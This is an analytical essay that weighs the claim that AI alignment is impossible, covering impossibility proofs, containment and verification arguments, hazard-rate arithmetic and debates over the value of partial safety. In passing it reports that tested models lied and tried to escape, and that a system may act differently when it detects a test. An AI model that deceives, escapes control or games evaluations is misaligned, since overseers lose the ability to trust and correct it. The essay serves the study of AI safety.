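# The claim that AI alignment is impossible and safety research therefore pointless

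## The claim, its three steps and who accepts them

AI safety research is meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from testing systems before release to proving what safety methods can't do. Much of the concern behind the field is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. The fatalist claim is that nobody can align such a system, and that AI safety research is therefore pointless.

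Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. Control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop the system. Either can exist without the other. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives an example of alignment without control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the paper that believers in impossibility rely on most often. Parents are far more capable than their baby and mostly want what is good for it, but the baby is not in control. He gave an example of control without alignment in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). A self-driving car obeys its passenger's order to stop by braking hard in the middle of a highway, which nobody wanted.

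A guarantee is certainty that a system will never fail in a specified way, which is much stronger than a low probability of failure. People who call alignment impossible don't always say which of the two they mean. Varying definitions add to the confusion. Yampolskiy's paper collects more than thirty for the control problem and related problems. One requires only that AI systems behave broadly as their operators intend, while another requires a guarantee that unaligned intelligences never come into existence. A person could reasonably think the second is hopeless and the first is an ordinary engineering goal. Yampolskiy himself formulates the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

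### The argument laid out

Written as an argument, the fatalist claim has three premises:

1. No one can align or control a superintelligence.
2. A problem that no one can fully solve is not worth working on.
3. Someone will build superintelligence anyway.

Therefore research on AI safety is pointless.

The conclusion needs all three steps. If alignment is possible, research might succeed. If partial solutions have value, research that lowers the chance of disaster is worth doing even though some chance remains. The premise that superintelligence is inevitable is easier to overlook, because the other two already support a narrower conclusion, that trying to align a superintelligence is wasted effort. But safety research also includes testing and the study of limits, and if people can choose not to build superintelligence, they need reasons to make that choice. A convincing demonstration that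 alignment is impossible would then be one of the most useful results the field could produce.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is somewhat broader than they support. They concern superintelligence and don't apply to narrow AI, which is built for a limited task. Yampolskiy's paper treats a tic-tac-toe program, whose source code a person can check completely, as controllable and safe in every sense. So a fatalist has to restrict the conclusion to research aimed at superintelligence, or argue that no other harm from AI matters enough to work on.

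### Two senses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" in the first premise is also ambiguous. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished two ways people use it. Some mean there is a mathematical proof that something can't exist or can't happen, given specified axioms. Others mean "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. He noticed the distinction when other AI researchers called problems impossible that looked quite solvable to him by then, though they would have intimidated him far more when he was starting out. Another essay in the same online collection, Read the Sequences, lists things his younger self had dismissed as impossible in the second sense, including "You can't prove an AI correct."

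Someone who says "I can't see any way" to align AI is describing the ideas they have now, and research is the usual way to get new ones. On that basis alone, they can call safety research unlikely to succeed, but they can't conclude that it is futile, which the fatalist claim requires. A proof of impossibility would be much stronger support, but only to the extent that its axioms match the systems people build.

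Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction and then claims the stronger sense for his own paper, promising rigorous argument and, where possible, mathematical proof. He also quotes another of Yudkowsky's texts from 2008, in which Yudkowsky warns against making such a claim. Yudkowsky argued there that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute, and that people had been just as sure heavier-than-air flight was impossible. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will get around to solving it in time. That view is also bleak, but if time is what's missing, the sensible responses are to work faster or find more time rather than give up.

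Yampolskiy may hold the stronger sense less firmly than his conclusion suggests. He concludes that no possible design for a superintelligence is safe. But earlier in the paper, when he sets out the problem, he writes that no one currently knows with any confidence whether it is solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable. His argument combines formal results with expert quotations and analogies. It covers only what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves easier cases to later work.

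### Yampolskiy on whether research should go on

*On Controllability of AI* expresses two attitudes to safety research. In the introduction and the discussion, Yampolskiy argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but that researchers on AI control never did. He says anyone setting out to build a controlled AI should first show that this is possible, so "as not to waste precious resources". He places the burden of proof on the optimists, who would ideally meet it by constructing a working method. Read by itself, this part of the paper could be used to support the fatalist view that safety research is pointless.

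In the closing pages, however, Yampolskiy compares his results with the incompleteness theorems. Those theorems showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but mathematicians kept working. He writes that his own results "should not serve as an excuse for AI safety researchers to give up" and takes them as a reason for more people and money to enter the field. He argues that AI may never become completely safe, but that people can make it safer in proportion to their efforts, which he considers far better than doing nothing. His suggestions include using collections of powerful but narrow systems in place of one general system, and reviewing proposed safety mechanisms for flaws that the mechanisms themselves introduce.

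These passages are consistent if the demand for a proof applies to people who want to build superintelligence and the call for funding applies to people who want to reduce its risks. The text only partly supports this reading, because the complaint in the introduction is about research on control in general. The appeal to make AI safer bit by bit is also hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier claim that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake.

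By 2021 Yampolskiy was emphasizing what people should do differently. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that if the problem is unsolvable, "our actions should be very different" from asking for another billion dollars in research grants. When the host, Lucas Perry, brought up a scheme in which a chain of progressively smarter systems helps keep each successor aligned, Yampolskiy called it a great proposal and was glad that people were working on it. But he doubted it would work, partly because each step adds chances for error and partly because he thinks "alignment" lacks a coherent target when people's values conflict and change.

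He sounded harsher on 1 September 2026, talking to Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification. He now called control of superintelligence a "perpetual safety machine", as hopeless as perpetual motion, because it would have to work forever without a mistake. He said it had taken him almost a decade to see this, and that experts, unlike the general public, tend to answer that they could control superintelligence with more grant money, more time and a smarter team. Asked how his profession had received his views, he said that he had met no real counterargument, "but, some people get paid really well to keep working on it".

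That remark is probably the nearest he comes to the fatalist claim, but it is a passing jab at researchers' motives, not a judgment that their work has no effect. In the same conversation he accepted that confining an AI to an isolated environment makes it safer and gives people more time, though he expects confinement to fail eventually. He complained that companies test their models, find them lying and trying to escape, and release them anyway, and he asked what the point was. He was criticizing the decision to release the models, since by his own account the tests had found the problem. He is also still doing safety research himself, if the term includes the study of limits. He told Hagens that he was trying to publish further proofs to persuade anyone not yet convinced.

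Yampolskiy holds the first premise as strongly as anyone. He is inconsistent on the second, though his explicit advice to researchers goes against it. He rejects the third. He expects AI systems to begin improving themselves without human help around 2027 if things continue as they are, but he thinks people could prevent this. "Not doing things is very easy," he told Hagens, and he wants a permanent ban.

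In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. In their analysis, Yampolskiy's argument is a single nested chain from the perpetual-motion comparison to the conclusion that no one can guarantee permanent safety. Any conclusion about the value of safety research would need further premises. They also paired him with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks overstated. The two agree on what AI can do today and on how bad extinction would be, but disagree about forecasts and mechanisms, such as how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle change either man's mind on these questions, which is a further reason not to treat the first premise as settled.

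### People who come close to the full claim

A signed statement of the whole fatalist claim is hard to find. Its parts appear separately, often in forum posts and comments. The whole claim appears mainly as a view that writers warn against or attribute to others. In his line about excuses, for example, Yampolskiy warns readers against drawing the fatalist conclusion from his paper.

Many people assert only the first premise. The forum user behind *brycestansfield's shortform* thinks that "we live in a world where alignment is impossible", because there is no shorter way to learn what a complex AI model will do than to run it. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, went further in early 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He called alignment "a fool's errand" and argued that safety tests can at best create an illusion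 of progress, because the same test results always fit both a well-behaved system and one that will misbehave later. That is close to the fatalist verdict on alignment research as currently practised. But Arvan then proposes to handle AI the way societies handle people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Working out how to deter an AI would also be safety research.

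The blog post *On the Impossibility of AI Alignment* (2023) argues similarly from a weaker premise. Alignment "seems completely impossible to achieve", its author writes, because a slight design error could be disastrous, the inner workings of AI models are incomprehensible, and people disagree about what an AI should want. These are all reasons of the "can't see any way" kind. The author then suggests that people could live with unaligned superintelligences as they already live with corporations and governments, which are more powerful than any individual and only roughly share human goals. Competition would limit each system's power, and firm rules would limit what any of them may do. As the author concedes, relying on competition requires superintelligence to arrive slowly, since a system that pulls ahead overnight has no rival to check it. For the rules, the author proposes research on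 "restricted AIs", starting with the small test of proving that a complicated program will never print the word "paperclip".

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more tentative in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They think it may be impossible to predict the actions of a system more intelligent than the predictor. If so, they want a radical rethinking of AI safety and its relation to politics, which falls well short of abandoning the field.

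Two other posts on that forum come closer to combining all the premises. *Risk of AI deceleration*, written in the spring of 2023 after an open letter had called for a pause on large AI experiments, opens by declining to advocate alignment research, because aligning future AI with humans seems impossible to its author. The post treats partial success as nearly worthless because an AI's values would drift sooner or later, so any delay "just kicks the can down the road". It adds that nothing short of a benevolent anti-AI dictatorship could stop AI research. Yet the author still encourages people to work on alignment and allows that the impossibility hypothesis may be wrong. The post mainly argues against regulation, which the author thinks would slow down a technology that could greatly reduce suffering. The claim that nobody can stop AI mainly supports that argument.

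The other post is *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can reason at a human level in every domain. A. Nobody argues that any AGI will eventually rewrite its goals and escape oversight, and that competition between companies and between states leaves no realistic way to stop its development. A. Nobody wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help and drew some confidence from the fact that the chatbot found no serious flaws. A commenter replied, fairly, that a language model tends to reinforce a user's framing. In the discussion below the essay, A. Nobody calls alignment "structurally impossible" and says that the fight is probably already lost. Someone who believes this has every premise needed to recommend giving up, except perhaps the one about partial solutions. A. Nobody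 still recommends trying, as a matter of obligation, and wants to force a proper public conversation "before the last window closes", which makes sense only if the outcome is still open.

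## What the impossibility proofs show and do not show

The most rigorous support for the first premise comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and can't do. Its central notion is undecidability. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input.

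Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose such an algorithm, D, existed. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's code as input and uses D to find out whether that program halts when run on its own code. G runs forever if D's answer is yes, and halts if D's answer is no. When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of D's answer, so D is wrong about G and can't exist.

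### From halting to harm

Suppose that a checker could take any program and determine, correctly and in finite time, whether it ever does harm. Take any program M and any input w, and build a new program P with two steps:

1. Run M on w, cut off from the outside world so that this step harms nobody.
2. Do something harmful.

P does harm exactly when M halts on w, so the checker's verdict on P would reveal whether M halts on w. This works for every M and w, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists.

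In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published the general result, now called Rice's theorem, that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof uses the same trick. It chooses a program q so that exactly one of q and a program that never outputs anything has the property. It then builds a new program that runs M on w before behaving like q. Whether the new program has the property depends on whether M halts.

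The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. It is easy to check, for example, whether a program contains any instruction for using a network.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reduction to superintelligence. They model a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They prove that predicting harm is undecidable for arbitrary programs. Then they assume that a superintelligence can run every program and has at least one harmful action available, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

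Under the theorem's definition, a containment strategy must prevent all harm and also permit everything harmless. A strategy that never lets the system act would prevent all harm but wouldn't count. The theorem rules out blocking exactly the harmful actions, but it does not rule out a cautious strategy that also blocks some harmless ones.

The assumption that a superintelligence can run every program also does not rule out proving it harmless. An interpreter that runs any program it receives and then discards the output is provably harmless. Whether a system can cause harm depends on which actions it can take as a result of what it computes, and that depends on its design.

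Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. Fox (2024) disputes this use in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding such traits isn't necessarily impossible. The step from programs to machines needs care because the same program may be harmless on an isolated laptop and dangerous when it runs a power station.

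Even without Fox's objection, it is easy to slide between three different statements:

- No algorithm correctly judges every program.
- No one can verify this particular program.
- This particular program is unsafe.

Rice's theorem shows only that no algorithm can judge every program. People may still be able to analyze particular programs, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper shows. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols of any halting program its size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, and when the paper appeared, no one had managed to analyze about 40 of the programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all with a computer-checked proof.

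A program may be safe even if nobody can verify it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that admits a program only on finite, checkable evidence that it will never perform a forbidden operation. One program goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and performs the operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program today, but searches up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> have found no counterexample, and most people would bet that the program is safe.

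Another of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the gatekeeper's rules never certify an unsafe program, no such certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the operation, so it is safe even though the rules can't certify it. Anyone who trusts the rules can use this argument to conclude that the program is safe.

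The fatalist's first premise is about every possible superintelligence, but Rice's theorem shows only that each checker fails on some programs. It does not show whether those programs include any that people would want to build.

### Programs built to be checked

Engineers choose which programs to build, and can choose ones that come with a proof, so they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues make this argument in detail in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). (A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.) They accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI model. But if developers start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build infinitely many systems that all have the property.

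The property they care about most is halting. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations between input and output. Developers can then add a judge function that examines each output. If it rejects one, the system returns an acceptable default instead, so every final output passes the judge's test. Halting is harder to guarantee for agents, because they run a model in a loop that may never end. They propose forcing the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

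These measures all reduce capability. The default answers make the system less accurate, the filter adds running time, and the step limit rules out open-ended work. Melo and colleagues also assume someone has already written the judge function, which they recognise as the main practical difficulty. Halting makes alignment decidable, but the system may still turn out to be misaligned.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, like those in train scheduling, while a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible. People already verify individual programs written in fully general languages,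 since each proof only has to cover one program. The Linux kernel even checks extension programs automatically, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some harmless ones. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large AI model, let alone a superintelligence, and it may turn out to be infeasible, but Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will keep repeating the same loop, so if it has done no harm by then, it never will. But there are far too many possibilities to check in practice. Even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10<sup>301</sup> possible values.

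Cleverer checking doesn't always help. Pérez-Acle proved, under standard assumptions about the computer, that any always-correct checker needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some short programs. These hard cases run the checker on their own code and then do the opposite of its prediction. Such programs seem to arise rarely by chance. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle could classify. This is only mildly reassuring, since an AI trying to pass its tests may resemble the hard cases more than it resembles a random program.

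### What a survey of the proofs concluded

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of theorems and conjectures that bear on AI. It concludes that the deductive results, which include Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. It leaves open how high a probability is enough. It also finds that some theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

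The survey's table marks Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". The proof relies on self-reference, as in the order "disobey this order", which nobody can consistently obey or disobey. It concerns only explicit control, where a system carries out commands almost literally. As the survey points out, the same proof applies to control over any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to self-control. People do control themselves and each other well enough for many purposes, so safety can't require the kind of control that the proof rules out.

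*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety carries over to safety with a small permitted error, which seems to contradict the survey. The claim is right in the sense that no algorithm can decide exactly, for every program, whether it fails on fewer than one input in a million, because that is itself a non-trivial property. But engineers can estimate the failure rate. If they test a system on three million inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use, can recognise every failure, and see none, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The weak point is the sampling, because conditions change and a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

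### Results from 2026

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can simultaneously be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system). Agarwal also argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties. In a small experiment on a network with two inputs, a fast and sound method certified regions covering up to 49% of the safe area and correctly returned no verdict on regions covering 64% or more.

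Both parts of the argument are narrower than the title suggests. One part shows that sound and complete verification is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models aren't strictly of this kind, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For them, the result is that verification is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

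The other part concerns evidence from finitely many tests. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 for inputs above some threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish a system with threshold 0.04 from one with threshold 0.06, but a verifier that reads the code can see the threshold. So this part limits what testing from the outside can establish, and research on the inner workings of AI models could in principle avoid that limit.

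Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, deals with systems that rewrite themselves. Exhaustive search can check a fixed, finite system, though perhaps only at enormous cost. The paper's main theorem is about what happens next. Given a rule by which programs modify themselves, and which turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. (As stated, the theorem covers only safety properties that a program violates by never producing any output, but the proof adapts easily to others.)

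Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the paper defines a system as narrow once its behaviour stops changing through self-modification. A system that could do every human job but no longer rewrote itself would be narrow. Gumbau Mezquita also explicitly denies that self-modifying systems must be unsafe, and describes ways to avoid the theorem. For example, developers can restrict a system to a small, fixed set of modifications, although this limits how much it can improve itself.

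The paper also replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite configuration doesn't yield a guarantee for all possible finite configurations, and that guaranteeing them all is a separate undecidable problem. That's true, but engineers need the guarantee only for configurations their system can reach, and restricting self-modification also limits which ones it can reach.

Another limit concerns communication rather than verification. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* treats alignment as approximate agreement among many agents on many objectives. Once either number is large enough, the agents must exchange a substantial amount of information to agree, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. This doesn't make agreement impossible, but it is a reason to aim for agreement on fewer objectives.

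Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on several of these results to argue that alignment isn't solvable, meaning that no one can reliably guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. The paper gives little support to fatalism, despite its title. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann also calls alignment "an important form of risk control".

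### Arguments from superior intelligence

Some of the best-known arguments for impossibility don't depend on computability theory. Yampolskiy's argument that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, for example, is a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no one can predict all its decisions.

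The unpredictability proof may well be correct, but it concerns precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Someone playing chess against a strong engine can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can be very confident that it will win. The engine's designers can also be sure that it will make only legal moves, because they programmed it that way. Safety depends on coarser predictions like these, for instance that a system won't kill anyone. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and ask how much predictability is enough. However, the chess player's confident prediction is of their own defeat, and predicting good outcomes from a superintelligence requires some reason to think its goals are good.

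Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence leads to an infinite regress, because only a system of comparable ability could control it, and that system would need a controller of its own. Gumbau Mezquita proves a version of this for supervisors that are themselves general and self-modifying. However many there are, no algorithm can certify in advance that the top one will keep working correctly. The theorem doesn't cover a supervisor that never rewrites itself, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor always has blind spots, and that some possible modification would exploit them.

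However, checking can be much easier than doing. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that no human could have found. If an AI had to attach a proof of safety to each action, the regress could end with a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this scheme too, and notes that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. The scheme also requires a formal definition of safety, which seems a much bigger obstacle than the regress because nobody has one for most of what people would want from a superintelligence.

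Yampolskiy also quotes a purported theorem that the "global" control problem, keeping every advanced AI everywhere under control, has no solution. In one of its proofs, an attacker takes an AI that has been proved safe, removes its safety features, and distributes the altered copy so widely that no one can recall it. This danger is real, but it concerns what people do with AI, and the proof's premise is a provably safe system, which fatalists consider impossible.

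The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that self-sufficient machinery would, over a long enough time, make the environment lethal to humans. Such machinery would have to maintain and reproduce its own parts, under physical conditions that differ from those human bodies need. Parts vary, and the variants whose side effects make the surroundings more suitable for machines will tend to persist and spread. Any built-in control system, they argue, can detect and correct only some of these effects. The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require the AI to have hostile goals. But it assumes that this selection will outpace correction indefinitely, which is an empirical premise that no theorem establishes. Digital copying with error correction can make uncorrected variation extremely rare. A controller also doesn't have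 to track every side effect to keep a few vital quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, within a range that people can survive. The nearest formal result is the good regulator theorem, which shows that the simplest optimal controller of a system must behave like a model of that system. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

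## Whether imperfect safety is worth working for

The impossibility proofs rule out guaranteed safety but not partial safety, which makes failure less likely or less severe. The fatalist's second premise is that partial safety isn't worth working for. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper supports this premise when it states that where existential impacts are concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety", although it closes with an appeal to make AI safer bit by bit.

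The chance of extinction can be higher or lower, although that remark is true in the sense that extinction itself doesn't come in degrees. A person forced to play Russian roulette has good reason to prefer one bullet in the gun to five.

Yampolskiy also argues that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed yet should "just wait longer". If failure is certain, lowering the chance of it this year only postpones it.

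### What a yearly risk adds up to

Whether failure is certain depends on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened yet. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 0.5% every year | 61% | 0 |
| 1% a year at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% |
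| 1% in year 1, a half of that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 95% | 0 |

With a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yampolskiy is right that if the annual risk stays constant, however small it is, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. But halving the risk doubles the average time until catastrophe from 100 years to 200, and most people alive today would care about that difference.

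Failure isn't certain just because some risk always remains. If the hazard halves every decade, there is some risk in every year, but the yearly hazards add up to only 20 percentage points however long one waits (10 from the first decade, 5 from the second, and so on), and the chance of survival never falls below about 82%. In general, there is some chance of surviving forever if and only if the yearly hazards have a finite sum and none of them is 100%.

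In the last row, the hazards add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance of avoiding it for the first million years is still about 87%.

None of this is a reason to expect the hazard to fall, and it could rise as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. If it starts at 1% a year and doubles every decade, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 4%. Halving the hazard throughout raises that to about 20%, because it amounts to starting the same rise ten years later. That is a big improvement, but it wouldn't be enough on its own.

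*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to worry that nearly aligned AI could be as bad as unaligned AI. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training makes the AI's ratings match human ratings on all but a small fraction of them. As the AI grows more powerful, it becomes ever more certain to bring about the state it rates highest. If humans consider no state perfect, one wrong rating can be enough to cause the worst outcome. The paper's example is a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The AI agrees with people about three of them but gives the top rating to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

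The theorem shows that such an AI can pass through training, but not how often training would produce one. It also concerns an AI that always takes its top-rated option. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that don't, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated fraction of their options. If a quantilizer has a million options, one of them disastrously overrated, and it draws evenly from the top 1%, it will pick the disaster about once in 10,000 choices. That makes it partially safe, although a widely used system would make 10,000 choices quickly.

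### What a 10% chance is worth

Suppose someone is 90% sure that alignment is impossible and has $1 billion to give away. All the numbers here are invented. If alignment is possible, the money would raise the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point. Averaged over both cases, it would raise the chance by a tenth of a point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the best alternative charity saves a life for every $5,000, it would save 200,000 lives with the same money.

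The donor's pessimism cuts the value of the research to a tenth, but the research is still 40 times better than the alternative. The least certain input is the one percentage point, since nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys. The two options break even at 0.025 points, so a donor who expects the research to achieve less than that should give the money to the charity.

The donor might also expect more from efforts to stop the development of superintelligence, or from making institutions more resilient to harm from AI, which Großmann favours. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come will delay measures people already need. This is a sensible argument about priorities, but research isn't pointless just because another option would do more good. The possibility of solving alignment still gives the research some expected value for anyone who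 isn't certain that alignment is impossible.

The calculation assumes that safety research does no harm if it fails. Some philosophers dispute that.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures may be worse than useless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so whoever gives it to her exchanges a few broken bones for a probable death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

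1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle because its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible. They consider three kinds of reply and find the argument surprisingly hard to answer.

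Optimists, who deny that failure is certain, need safety to improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster tends to come later and so to be worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because safety measures depend on people, rules and devices whose reliability has a ceiling. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, while destruction requires no precision. Relying on AI to supply the extra safety won't work if its power to protect and its power to harm grow together, because random fluctuations will sooner or later put harm ahead, and by then the stakes will be higher.

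Mitigators accept that safety measures will eventually fail and want to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber who will fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation meets the same obstacles as prevention, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also delay failures or make their timing more variable, and either effect raises the expected damage if late failures are much worse than early ones. But they concede that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell.

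Holists object to judging safety work by the first failure alone. A worse first failure might teach people more, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They also argue that even if the catastrophe is unavoidable, people should still prevent the smaller disasters before it, just as they should save a village from a terrorist even if they can't stop later attacks on a town and a city. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety work makes one failure worse, it makes each later failure worse too, and that the balance of benefits and harms is too speculative to rely on. They find the case of the unavoidable catastrophe more complicated, but reply that nobody can be sure it is coming, and that AI that seems safe may attract funding and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

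The argument depends mainly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that an early failure would kill 100,000 people and a later one a million. If one of the two must happen, the early one is better. But if a safety measure turns a certain early failure into a 5% chance of the later one, expected deaths drop from 100,000 to 50,000. The third premise also depends on certainty, because AI has no "power at its first failure" in a future where it never fails. Averaging over only the futures with a failure leaves out the main purpose of safety measures, which is to prevent failure. Cappelen and colleagues give a version of the argument that allows for uncertainty about the damage and the effect of safety measures, but it still assumes that failure is certain.

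A weaker version of the argument still holds. A safety technique can do more harm than good if it mainly lets a company deploy a much more powerful system while disaster remains fairly likely. In the same example, a measure that left a 50% chance of the later failure would raise expected deaths to 500,000.

Certainty is most plausible for the modest threshold of 10,000 deaths and much harder to defend for extinction. In their reply to the holists, Cappelen and colleagues themselves call complete certainty of an AI Armageddon implausible. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, criticises another paper Cappelen co-wrote for inferring destruction too quickly from conflict. Nation-states also have goals that conflict with those of many people, but this alone is little reason to think they will destroy humanity. Similarly, power is useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an AI would seek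 it regardless of the consequences. Svarc's points show a gap in these arguments for expecting destruction, but they don't show that the risk is low.

Safety work can also lower the power AI has when it first fails. For example, a test that exposes a dangerous system can persuade its developers not to deploy it. The argument that some safety research makes the outcome worse is also hard for a fatalist to use, because it implies that research has effects and that it matters which kind people do.

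### Rare failures and second chances

Großmann, who calls alignment unsolvable, objects to settling for "nearly aligned" on different grounds, arguing that rare failures add up at scale. If a system fails once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%, and a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. Großmann adds that a single failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from alignment. Großmann still grants that alignment research has value, since much of it gives useful insight into how models fail. A tenfold cut in the failure rate would also prevent about 900 of the 1,000 failures, though the remaining 100 would still be far too many if any one of them would be fatal to humanity.

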